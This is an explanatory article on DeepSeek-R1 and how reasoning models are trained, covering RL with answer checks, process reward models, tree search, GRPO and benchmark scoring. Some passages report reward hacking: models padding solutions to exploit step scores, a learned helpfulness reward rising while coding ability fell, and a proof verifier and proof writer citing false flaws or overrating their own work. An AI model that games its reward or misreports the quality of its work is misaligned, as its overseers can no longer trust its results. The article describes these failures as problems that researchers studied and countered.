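# DeepSeek-R1 and the rapid replication of reasoning-model training across labs

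## What a reasoning model is and what was known before R1

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length, in what is called a chain of thought, before it answers. The American company OpenAI had announced its own reasoning model, o1, four months earlier but kept the training method secret. DeepSeek published its method and let anyone download the model. Within months, other companies and university groups had trained reasoning models in similar ways, some for very little money. Newer models have long since passed the scores of that period, but the argument about what R1 revealed still depends on those scores.

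### How developers train a language model

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the stage that uses the most computing power, developers run trillions of tokens through the model and adjust the parameters to raise the probability it assigns to each actual next token. The result, called a base model, has absorbed a great deal of knowledge. But as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, pre-training optimizes it to continue text, not to follow instructions. A base model given the line "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because the web contains many lists of quiz questions.

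Supervised fine-tuning deals with that by collecting pairs of requests and good replies and training the model to imitate the replies. After enough pairs like "What is the capital of France?" and "Paris", the model answers questions. But imitation can be no better than the examples it copies. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1* that solutions written by people are often poor material for training a model to reason, because people tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts that got them to the answer.

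In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model learns from its own attempts, or rollouts, rather than by copying example replies. Each attempt gets a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at 17 × 24. If ten end in 408 and score 1, and the other six score 0, training shifts the model toward whatever it did in those ten. For chat models such as GPT-4, the score came from a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. Scores can be more reliable in mathematics and programming, because a short program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against tests.

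### Chains of thought, and what to reward

By 2022 researchers had found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt makes a language model write intermediate steps and get more answers right. Reasoning models do this at much greater length and without the prompt. One training example printed in *DeepSeek-R1* solves a competition problem that asks for the one positive integer n that makes a certain quantity a whole number. The chain of thought reduces the quantity to √(n⁴ + 289) and continues, "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps." The check confirms the result, and the chain then sets n⁴ + 289 equal to m² and rearranges this into (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. Since 289 factors only as 1 × 289 or 17 × 17, and 17 × 17 would make n zero, the factors must be 1 and 289, which gives n² = 144 and n = 12.

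The model can use every line of that working when it predicts the next line, so a longer chain means more computation on the question. For these models, "thinking time" refers only to this extra computation.

An outcome reward scores such an attempt on its last line alone, giving 1 for an answer of 12 and 0 for anything else. The reward is zero at every token before the last. This method takes little computation, but it ignores the quality of the intermediate steps. An attempt that finds the factorization but gets the square root of 144 wrong scores 0, while one that guesses 12 scores 1. A process reward model, which is a second model trained to score each step, would credit the factorization and mark down the error. But that second model has to be built, and RL often exploits its mistakes. This is called reward hacking, in which the model being trained gets a high score by exploiting a flaw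 in the reward instead of doing the task. DeepSeek preferred fixed rules wherever a question allowed them, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives resistance to manipulation as the reason.

Distillation avoids much of this labor. A developer has a strong model write out solutions to, say, a thousand problems, and then fine-tunes a weaker model on them. Dean Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, notes that the practice had been common for years, because it costs far less than training the weaker model to the same standard from scratch. Distillation also gives a company a commercial reason to hide its model's chains of thought. The research group Epoch AI observed after R1's release that a limited amount of fine-tuning on reasoning text is enough to turn a base model into a competent reasoner, so a company that displays this text gives others training data.

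### How the scores work

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, is the test that comes up most often in this history. The Mathematical Association of America sets 15 questions to be answered in three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. This format is convenient for testing models because a program can mark the answers and a blind guess is right about one time in a thousand.

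Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Pass@1 averages over this. If a model makes k attempts at a question and pᵢ is 1 when attempt i is correct and 0 when it is not, then

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k,

averaged over all the questions. Twelve correct attempts out of sixteen give 0.75. DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question for AIME. Majority voting (also "consensus", or cons@64 with 64 attempts) takes the most common final answer and marks only that. If 28 of 64 attempts end in 12, and the other 36 scatter over a dozen different numbers, the vote returns 12 and the question counts as solved, although pass@1 on it is only 0.44. The two measures can differ a lot, and comparing one model's pass@1 with another's majority vote is an easy way to mislead. Nor does a gap of a point or two on AIME mean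 much, since a single question on a 15-question paper is worth almost seven.

### What OpenAI showed in September 2024

OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), posted on September 12, and released an early version, o1-preview, in ChatGPT at the same time. It compared both models with GPT-4o, its general chat model, on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

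| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 | GPQA Diamond, pass@1 | GPQA Diamond, majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

(The body of the post gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%; the lower figure comes from the appendix.) Voting added nine points to o1's AIME score but almost nothing on GPQA, probably because wrong answers to a multiple-choice question fall on only a few options. OpenAI also raised o1's AIME score to 93% by sampling 1,000 attempts per problem and ranking them with a learned scoring function.

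Two charts in the post mattered more than the startling jump from GPT-4o. One plotted o1's AIME accuracy against the computing power used for RL, and the other against the computing power used for thinking during the test. Accuracy climbed smoothly in both. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying the computing power. Even so, the charts showed two new ways to improve models by scaling up, when developers had until then relied mainly on bigger pre-training runs. OpenAI described the limits on this kind of scaling as substantially different from those of pre-training.

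OpenAI's post attributes the result to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that works through the chain of thought and is highly data-efficient, but gives little other technical detail. Users of o1 saw only a model-written summary of its chains of thought, though the post included a handful of full examples. OpenAI said it hid the raw chains partly for safety. It wanted to monitor them for signs of, for instance, manipulation of the user, so it could not train them to look acceptable, and it therefore did not want to show them to customers. It also cited competitive advantage.

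### What outsiders could work out

Much about o1 was already public. Its training relied mainly on reinforcement learning (RL), through which it learned to catch its own errors and drop an approach that was failing. The gains were largest where answers are easy to check. In blind comparisons, people strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some ordinary writing tasks, which is roughly what one would expect if the rewards had come from checkable problems. ARC Prize, which runs a contest built on abstract puzzles, interpreted o1 as a model that applies chains of thought during training as well as in use, and found that it scored only modestly on those puzzles.

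But the post omitted nearly everything a rival would need to build a similar model. It did not specify the reward, so o1 might have learned from final answers alone or from a judgment on every step. It also did not include whether OpenAI had first paid people to write thousands of long chains of thought for the model to imitate, or how much computing power the RL had used. The learned scoring function showed that OpenAI had a model for grading attempts, but not whether that model was used in training. Some specialists guessed that the system was elaborate. On the day of the announcement, Jason Rute wrote in the Lean community's chat archive (2024) that o1 resembled the programs that prove theorems by combining search with RL.

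Ball recalls that many observers thought OpenAI's method was years ahead of any foreign competitor's. In his own very simple account, OpenAI took a good base model, rewarded it for correct answers to hard problems, and let it write at any length. This may well be right, but he published it eight days after R1 came out, so it is weak evidence of what anyone could have deduced the previous autumn.

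### DeepSeek before R1

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng, an engineering graduate of Zhejiang University, co-founded in 2015 to trade on the predictions of AI systems. According to Fortune (2025), he started buying Nvidia chips by the thousand in 2021, before the United States restricted their sale to China, and people who knew him thought it was an odd hobby. He launched DeepSeek in 2023, and High-Flyer paid for all of it. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that money had never been the problem, but the bans on advanced chips were. It is less clear how many chips he had. DeepSeek acknowledged having 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, and the analyst Dylan Patel guessed that it had more than 50,000 of the newer Hopper generation.

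In the same interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power as the world's best labs to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. DeepSeek was known mostly for closing that gap. Its V2 model, released in May 2024, cost users one yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, and set off a price war among China's largest technology companies. Specialists admired V2's architecture, but few people considered DeepSeek a rival to OpenAI in reasoning.

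On November 20, 2024, less than ten weeks after the o1 announcement, DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview on its website. In the launch notice, DeepSeek (2024) claimed that the model performed at the level of o1-preview on AIME and MATH, another set of competition problems. The notice also showed AIME scores rising with the length of the chain of thought, much as OpenAI's had. Users could read the whole chain of thought as it appeared. The base model was smaller than the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek 2.5, according to the newsletter article *Reasoning Revealed*.

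Chinese companies had a reputation for tuning their models to benchmarks, and in the forum thread *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, people tried on the first day to find out whether the model was as good as its scores. One of them tested it at length on high school competition problems and judged it exactly level with o1-preview, then found it worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. Its chains of thought were in clear English, with an occasional Chinese character. These informal trials are consistent with the official scores, and the gap between the model's math and its reading comprehension looks similar to o1's. The person who started the thread had thought that Chinese companies were at least a year behind, and no longer knew what to think. DeepSeek promised to release the model's parameters and a report, but had so far explained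 no more about its method than OpenAI had.

### The V3 base model

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1. V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, with 671 billion parameters of which it uses only 37 billion for any one token. In most layers, a small routing mechanism picks eight of 256 separate blocks, called "experts", to process each token, and one further block processes every token. The model can therefore store as much as a very large network, while each token takes about as much computation as in a network of 37 billion parameters. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and estimated the cost at under $6 million in rented chip time.

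The base version was strong in mathematics. In DeepSeek's own tests, it scored 61.6% on MATH, against 49.0% for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model. This matters for RL because a reward can reinforce only what the model already does some of the time. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, sixteen attempts will almost always contain no success, so there is nothing to reinforce. If it succeeds once in six, sixteen attempts will contain at least one success about 95% of the time. Epoch AI makes the same point and adds that most of the difficulty in getting such training to work is having a good, cheap and fast base model. DeepSeek's researchers credit the large amount of mathematics and code in V3's pre-training text with giving RL plausible solutions to select from.

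DeepSeek also fine-tuned V3 into an ordinary chat model, which scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explains that the chat model learned mathematics and programming partly from solutions generated by an internal R1 model, so its score partly reflects reasoning training. This also means that R1 existed in some form by December, and DeepSeek had said so publicly. The same report describes rewards based on checking a final answer or running test cases, along with the RL algorithm that DeepSeek would use for R1. Most of the parts of R1's training method were therefore public by New Year, but the report did not reveal that they would work with nearly everything else left out.

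Liang had told his interviewer in July that "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost." R1-Lite suggested that replication might not take long, though nobody outside DeepSeek knew when work on the model had begun. Perhaps o1 depended on a difficult discovery that DeepSeek's researchers were good enough to repeat. Or perhaps any competent lab with a strong base model would have found the same method, and OpenAI was ahead largely because it had kept the method secret.

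## Step-by-step rewards and tree search: the methods that were given up

After OpenAI announced o1, many outsiders guessed that it combined a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution, with tree search, in which a program explores many partial solutions and extends the promising ones. The guess was reasonable because OpenAI researchers had published an influential study of PRMs, and tree search had helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players. DeepSeek tried both methods early in R1's development and gave them up.

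### How to build a process reward model

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained a PRM on human judgments. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from the MATH set, one step per line, and people marked each line as positive, negative or neutral. If a solution went from 5x = 2(3x − 7) to 5x = 6x − 7, for instance, the second line would be marked negative, and the PRM would not be trained on the lines after it. The researchers collected 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions. They mainly chose solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each.

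The trained PRM gives each step a probability of being correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60. If one of the ten drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.06.

The simplest way to use such a score is reranking, which means sampling many solutions and returning the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems this way. They also tried 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each. The PRM got 72.9% right, against 61.3% for majority voting and 63.8% for an outcome reward model, which scores a solution only as a whole. The outcome model had trained on different solutions, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but the PRM also did better in a smaller experiment with identical data. The researchers deliberately left out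 RL, so their PRM only had to choose among solutions from a model that had never trained against it.

Hiring people who can check competition mathematics line by line is expensive, so Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced them with a program in *Math-Shepherd*. The program cuts a solution off after some step, has a language model finish it eight times, and compares the answers with the known one. If at least one is right, the step counts as good.

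These labels are easy to produce but noisy, because they measure whether the model can still reach the answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a step contains an error, but one continuation in ten still reaches the right answer, by fixing the error or by luck. The chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the faulty step gets a good label more often than not. A correct step in a hard problem can also get a bad label. If the model finishes correctly from that step only one time in twenty, all eight continuations miss 66% of the time.

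Even so, the resulting PRM was useful. Using it to choose among 256 solutions from DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model gave 47.0% accuracy on MATH, compared with 45.4% for majority voting. Shao and colleagues also used it for RL, with a reward at the end of every step. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model rose from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 31.3% when the reward came from an outcome model. The advantage was small, and training capped each text at 512 tokens, while reasoning models write chains of thought many times as long.

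### Searching a tree of solutions

A score for partial solutions can also steer a model while it is still writing. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the method AlphaGo used, treats the problem as the root of a tree and each possible next step as a branch. It repeats four operations:

1. Selection: starting from the root, the program follows the most promising branch at each fork until it reaches a step that it has not yet extended.
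2. Expansion: the language model proposes several candidates for the next step.
3. Simulation: the model continues from one candidate to a final answer. Alternatively, a value model, which is a network that estimates the chance of success from a partial solution, supplies a score right away.
4. Backpropagation: the program adds the result to the running total of every step on the path, and later selections use the new totals.

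"Promising" needs a definition, because a program that always follows the best branch so far may never discover a better one. The usual formula gives each step s the score

UCT(s) = Q(s) + c √(ln N_parent / N(s)),

where Q(s) is the average result of the passes through s, N(s) is the number of those passes, N_parent is the number of passes through the step before it, and c is a constant. Let a right answer count +1 and a wrong one −1, and let c be 1. After ten passes, step A has led to five right answers and two wrong ones, and step B to two right and one wrong. A has the better average, 0.43 against 0.33. But A's full score is 1.00 and B's is 1.21, because B has had fewer trials, so the program tries B next.

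The tree grows very fast. If the model proposes four candidates at every step, there are 16 partial solutions after two steps, 1,024 after five, about a million after ten and about a trillion after twenty. MCTS visits only a tiny fraction of them, so its estimates must be good enough to guide it to the right ones. The real number of possible steps is far larger than four. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, but a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000, so two tokens alone allow ten billion combinations.

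### Early attempts to copy o1

OpenAI had reported that o1 improved the longer it thought, as search programs do. In the weeks after o1 was announced, Qin, Li and colleagues studied eight of its published chains of thought for *O1 Replication Journey* (2024). They noticed that "wait" and "alternatively" tended to mark the places where o1 reconsidered, which reminded them of a program searching a tree of reasoning steps and backtracking from the bad ones. They therefore first planned to build such trees, score every step with a PRM, and write out a route through each tree, wrong turns included, as one long text for a model to imitate.

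The trees contained many useless steps, and text assembled from them was not always logically consistent. The team also considered having two models argue and having people write down their full working, including dead ends. Fine-tuning on 327 long examples raised accuracy on MATH by about eight points more than fine-tuning on direct solutions. By November the group had moved to plain distillation, and *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) reported results above o1-preview's.

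Qin and colleagues were right that o1 backtracks, but a model can backtrack inside a single chain of thought, by writing "wait" and starting again, without a separate program to manage a tree. The published examples are consistent with either a single chain of thought or a tree search.

### rStar-Math

The best evidence that the older methods could work came from Microsoft in January 2025, the month of R1's release. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined Monte Carlo tree search with a process reward model, using two small models of 7 billion parameters each, one to propose steps and the other to score them.

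Much of the design deals with noise in the step scores. Each step consists of a line of reasoning and some Python code, and the program discards any step whose code fails to run. This catches some errors, but a bad idea can still produce working code. The search then scores each remaining step based on how often it led to a right answer. Guan and colleagues considered these scores too imprecise to serve as exact targets, since it is hard to determine which of several correct steps is best. The scores do separate good steps from bad ones, so at each fork the researchers took the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring steps and trained the scoring model only to rank the good ones above the bad ones.

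Training ran for four rounds on 747,000 problems with known answers. In each round the search tried to solve the problems, usually with 16 passes per problem and up to 128 for the hardest in the last round. The two best correct solutions to each problem became fine-tuning data for a new step-writing model, and the step values became training data for a new scoring model.

| Round | Olympiad-level training problems solved | AIME 2024, step-writing model alone | AIME 2024, with search |
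|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 80.6% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

The search column uses 16 solutions per problem. With 64, the final system reached 53.3% on AIME and 90.0% on MATH, up from 0% and 58.8% for the base model.

The scoring model accounts for much of this gain. When an outcome reward model chose among complete solutions instead, the AIME score was 26.7%, no better than a single attempt without search. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but going from 26.7% to 50.0% means solving seven more of them, and scores on the other benchmarks rose too.

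Two claims about rStar-Math need qualifying. Guan and colleagues compared their 53.3% with o1-preview's score for a single attempt. With majority voting, o1-preview did slightly better than rStar-Math, and the full o1 was about 21 points ahead even without voting. The researchers also say the system works without distillation from a stronger model, but a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote the solutions for the first round. That model scored only 13.3% on AIME, so imitation cannot explain most of the later progress. Two 7-billion-parameter models had come close to o1-preview, and nobody had yet published such a result using RL on final answers alone.

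### What went wrong at DeepSeek

DeepSeek had good reason to expect PRMs to work. Peiyi Wang contributed to *Math-Shepherd* as an intern at the company, and *DeepSeek-R1* names Wang as one of the two people who created R1-Zero, R1's precursor, which was trained by checking its answers. The team explains in an appendix to the paper why it gave up on step scores.

One difficulty is defining a step. Lines of algebra are convenient units, but general reasoning does not divide so neatly. When a long chain of thought contains a wrong approach that is later corrected, it is unclear whether the wrong turn was a bad step. The scoring rule in *Let's Verify Step by Step* multiplies together each step's probability of being correct, so one clear error gives the whole solution a low score, even though a reasoning model has to learn to recover from errors. The rule also penalizes length, since a solution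 with 100 steps that are each 99% likely to be right scores only 0.37.

The steps then need labels, and DeepSeek found that automatic labels were not good enough and that human labeling could not scale. Finally, the model in training learns to exploit the PRM. Wang and colleagues describe how this can happen when the algorithm adds up the rewards for successive steps, which magnifies the PRM's mistakes. Suppose harmless filler, such as restating the problem, earns 0.9 points a line. Ten lines earn 9 points and thirty earn 27, so training favors padding. Retraining the PRM on padded solutions might fix that flaw, but it takes more computing power, and the model may learn to exploit another. DeepSeek concluded that PRMs are good at reranking answers and guiding search, but that their benefits in large-scale RL were small compared with the extra computation.

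For Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), DeepSeek prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, so that a search program could branch at each one. A value model guided every step of the search. The answers the search found became training data for both the language model and the value model, and the process repeated, much as in AlphaGo. The number of possible continuations was too large, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each step, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre solution. The value model was an even harder problem. Its errors affected everything the search produced, and DeepSeek could not get it to improve from round to round as AlphaGo's had.

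*DeepSeek-R1* adds that these failures do not show that the methods are incapable of producing good reasoning models. That caution seems right, since the appendix gives no scores and dates the failures to the early stages of the project. At the outset, DeepSeek was using base models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, on which ordinary RL failed too, so weak base models may be part of the explanation. rStar-Math succeeded with a very similar loop, but its scoring model never supplied the reward for RL. The step-writing model only imitated solutions whose final answers had passed a check, which left it much less room to exploit the scorer.

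### The trade-off in checking only the answer

DeepSeek was left with an outcome reward, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, made a similar choice for its Kimi k1.5 model that same month. Such a reward ignores the steps, so when an attempt goes wrong in line 40 of 50, training makes the 39 good lines less likely along with the bad one. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives another reason to want feedback on each step, which is that faulty steps can still lead to a right answer.

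Much of this evens out over many attempts. Suppose eight of sixteen attempts at a problem start by factoring an expression, and six of those eight succeed. The other eight start by guessing values, and two succeed. GRPO, DeepSeek's RL algorithm, compares each attempt with the others at the same question, so factoring becomes more likely and guessing less likely, even though nobody has scored either step. The model has to make more attempts this way, but the automatic labels in *Math-Shepherd* also require many attempts, and they too come entirely from whether final answers are right or wrong.

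In exchange, the check needs no second network, and a model can do little to exploit it beyond guessing luckily. It also works for a chain of thought of any length or style, including one that goes wrong and recovers. This matters more for reasoning models than for the models of 2023, whose solutions were short and rarely backtracked. The serious limitation is that someone must already know the answer, or at least have tests for it.

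### Where step-checking came back

Process reward models remained useful for choosing among finished answers, where no model is being trained to maximize their scores. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that voting or Monte Carlo tree search can complement R1, because its long chains of thought sometimes get stuck in a wrong line of reasoning.

Some researchers also kept working on step rewards for training. PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards), which came out at the start of January 2025, produces a reward for every token without any step labels. It trains a second language model on whole solutions, labeled only by whether the final answer is correct. A token's reward is proportional to the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability this second model gives the token and the probability a fixed reference model gives it. If the second model gives the token twice the reference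 probability, the reward is proportional to log 2, or about 0.69, and if it gives half, the reward is proportional to −0.69. According to Wang and colleagues, PRIME combines these token rewards with the ordinary outcome reward. It also updates the second model on fresh attempts throughout training, using only the answer checks the program already runs, which makes the constant retraining that deterred DeepSeek much easier.

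The resulting 7-billion-parameter model beat the math model that the Chinese company Alibaba had built from the same Qwen base model. Its model card, *Eurus 2 7B PRIME*, reports using about a tenth of Alibaba's data and model resources, and no separate data for the reward model, for which Alibaba had used 618,000 examples. The two models differ in too many ways to credit the token rewards alone. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), the earlier paper that introduced this kind of reward, found that adding real step labels brought no further improvement. Final answers seem to have already contained most of the information that mattered, at least for these models and problems.

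DeepSeek returned to checking the reasoning in November 2025. By then, models trained on final answers had nearly saturated AIME, but they still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted them as valid. A proof has no final number to compare with a known answer, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model as a verifier. It reads a whole proof, lists the problems it finds, and gives one score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier is a neural network that judges reasoning and provides the reward for training another model, which DeepSeek had avoided for reasoning tasks in R1. It is not strictly a PRM, because it doesn't score individual steps.

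Much of the design is meant to prevent reward hacking. At first the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while citing flaws that didn't exist, so Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the flaws were real. The proof-writing model also tended to rate its own work as correct even when the verifier could easily find errors. Its reward therefore weights the quality of the proof at 0.76 and the accuracy of its self-assessment at 0.24. A worthless proof can still earn 0.24 if the model rates it accurately, but earns nothing if the model rates it as perfect.

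The verifier also has to improve as the proofs do. Mathematicians scored the first proofs by hand, but in the last two rounds of training the labels came from running the verifier many times on each proof and confirming the flaws it reported. The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. For each problem, it started with 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times, and went through as many as 16 rounds of revision. This is also a form of search, but over whole proofs instead of a tree of single steps. It takes far more compute than comparing a final answer with a known one, and is worthwhile mainly because a proof can't be checked that way.

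Researchers in 2026 still distrust learned step scores as the main reward. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on them pick up the scorer's quirks instead of reasoning better, and uses a verifier to control when step-level feedback counts. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the scoring network with a programmed check on each step. This approach suits programming well because code can be run. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes PRLCoder, which labels individual lines of code by compiling and testing them.

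Researchers have also applied PRMs to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or editing files. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out, it is rarely obvious whether a single action was correct, so these PRMs have to estimate its value from how the task turned out, much as *Math-Shepherd* did for lines of algebra. Work on MCTS has continued mostly in mathematics. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) covers systems such as LLaMA-Berry, which compares solutions in pairs, and another that summarizes earlier steps to limit the computation the search needs. The leading companies disclose little about their rewards, so it is hard to tell how much of this work has reached the models people use.

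## R1-Zero: reinforcement learning with only an answer check

After giving up on step scores and tree search, DeepSeek tried a much simpler method. It trained the V3 base model with reinforcement learning (RL), without any supervised fine-tuning first, and rewarded it only for correct final answers and for putting the chain of thought in the right place. DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero. In DeepSeek's earlier RL work, the model had first learned to imitate worked solutions, and nobody had publicly shown that a language model could learn to reason at length without them. ARC Prize considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1 because the method removes the need for people to supply the reasoning.

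### The prompt and the reward

A base model only continues text, so DeepSeek put every question into the same short template, written so that a solution would be the natural continuation. The template describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant first thinks through the problem and then gives the answer, with each part inside its own pair of tags. It ends with the question and a cue for the assistant's reply. It contains no worked examples, and DeepSeek deliberately left out any advice to check the work or try a particular strategy, so that if such habits appeared, they would not come from the instructions.

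The accuracy reward is an ordinary outcome reward of 1 or 0. For math problems, the model must put its answer in a box so that a program can find it, and for programming problems, its code must pass a set of tests. The model earns the format reward by putting its reasoning between the right tags.

The questions had to suit this kind of marking. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek collected about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It excluded mathematical proofs because a program cannot mark them this way.

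DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score the rollouts, either step by step or as a whole, because it had found that long training runs with such scorers are prone to reward hacking. It later reported an example from training with a learned reward for helpfulness, in which the reward rose over several hundred steps while the model got worse at programming problems from the contest site Codeforces.

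Fixed rules can also give the wrong reward, since a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question earns full credit. But lucky guesses are not tied to any particular way of reasoning, so these errors tend to cancel out over many questions. A flaw in a reward network is more dangerous because it is consistent, so the model can learn to exploit it during training.

### How GRPO compares attempts

The algorithm for R1-Zero was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a 7-billion-parameter model. ("Policy" is the usual term in RL for the model in training.) For each question, the model writes a group of G rollouts, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. GRPO then gives each rollout i an advantage,

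Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where the mean is the average reward in the group and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Training makes the tokens of a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, and we ignore the format reward, the mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The 16 advantages sum to zero. A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts are correct. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and the others get −0.26 each.

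If all 16 rollouts are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. The model learns nothing about the question from these 16 attempts, despite the computing power used to generate them.

This can waste a lot of computation, even on easy questions. If the model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, all 16 rollouts will be correct 44% of the time, so more and more of the easy questions stop being useful as the model improves.

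### Doing without a value model

The standard algorithm for training chat models was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It also compares each reward with an expected reward, but the expectation usually comes from a value model, like the one that guided DeepSeek's tree search. If the value model predicts 0.25 and the attempt succeeds, the attempt did 0.75 better than expected. GRPO instead estimates the expected reward by averaging the group's rewards.

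A value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train when the only reward comes at the end. DeepSeek argues that long chains of thought make it even harder to predict the final reward from a partial response, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. If a solution contains an error at token 500, the value model has to predict whether the error will be corrected thousands of tokens later.

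DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH problems, using a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's λ setting was 0.95, the default in most open-source PPO software. When DeepSeek raised λ to 1, PPO came close to matching GRPO.

λ probably matters so much because PPO multiplies the direct effect of the final reward by λ for every token between a given token and the end. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 places from the end receives only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of the final reward directly, and the rest of its training signal comes through the value model's predictions. At λ = 1, the whole reward reaches every token, as it does in GRPO. GRPO reaches a similar result to a well-tuned PPO with one fewer network and less tuning, but the experiment does not show that it learns better.

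### The full objective

GRPO adjusts the model's parameters to maximize

J = average over questions of (1/G) Σᵢ [ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ ].

The sum runs over the G rollouts, and Aᵢ is the advantage from the earlier formula. The ratio

ρᵢ = π(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q)

measures how much training has changed the model since it wrote the rollouts. Here q is the question, oᵢ is rollout i, and π(oᵢ | q) is the probability that the current model would write that rollout in reply to the question. π_old is the same probability under the copy of the model that actually wrote it. The ratio starts at 1 and goes above 1 as the rollout becomes more likely. Without the other parts of the formula, maximizing ρᵢAᵢ would simply raise the probability of good rollouts and lower that of bad ones.

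The constant ε limits how far one set of rollouts can push the model. Clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) equals ρᵢ if it lies between the two limits, and the nearer limit otherwise. GRPO inherits clipping from PPO, for which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) suggests ε = 0.2. With this value, if a token had probability 0.30 when the model wrote it, the objective stops improving once the probability reaches 0.36 if the advantage is positive, or falls to 0.24 if the advantage is negative.

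The "min" matters when the probability has moved the wrong way. If the advantage is +1.73 but other updates have cut the token's probability from 0.30 to 0.15, the ratio is 0.5. The clipped term is then 0.8 × 1.73 = 1.38, and the unclipped term is 0.5 × 1.73 = 0.87. GRPO uses the smaller, unclipped term, which still changes with the ratio, so training can push the probability back up. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where random behavior scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. They got 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other limit.

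DeepSeek does not report the ε it used for R1-Zero. For the first RL stage of R1, it set ε to 10, which almost removes the clipping. The upper limit on the ratio of new to original probability becomes 11, and the lower limit becomes −9, which the ratio can never reach because probabilities are not negative.

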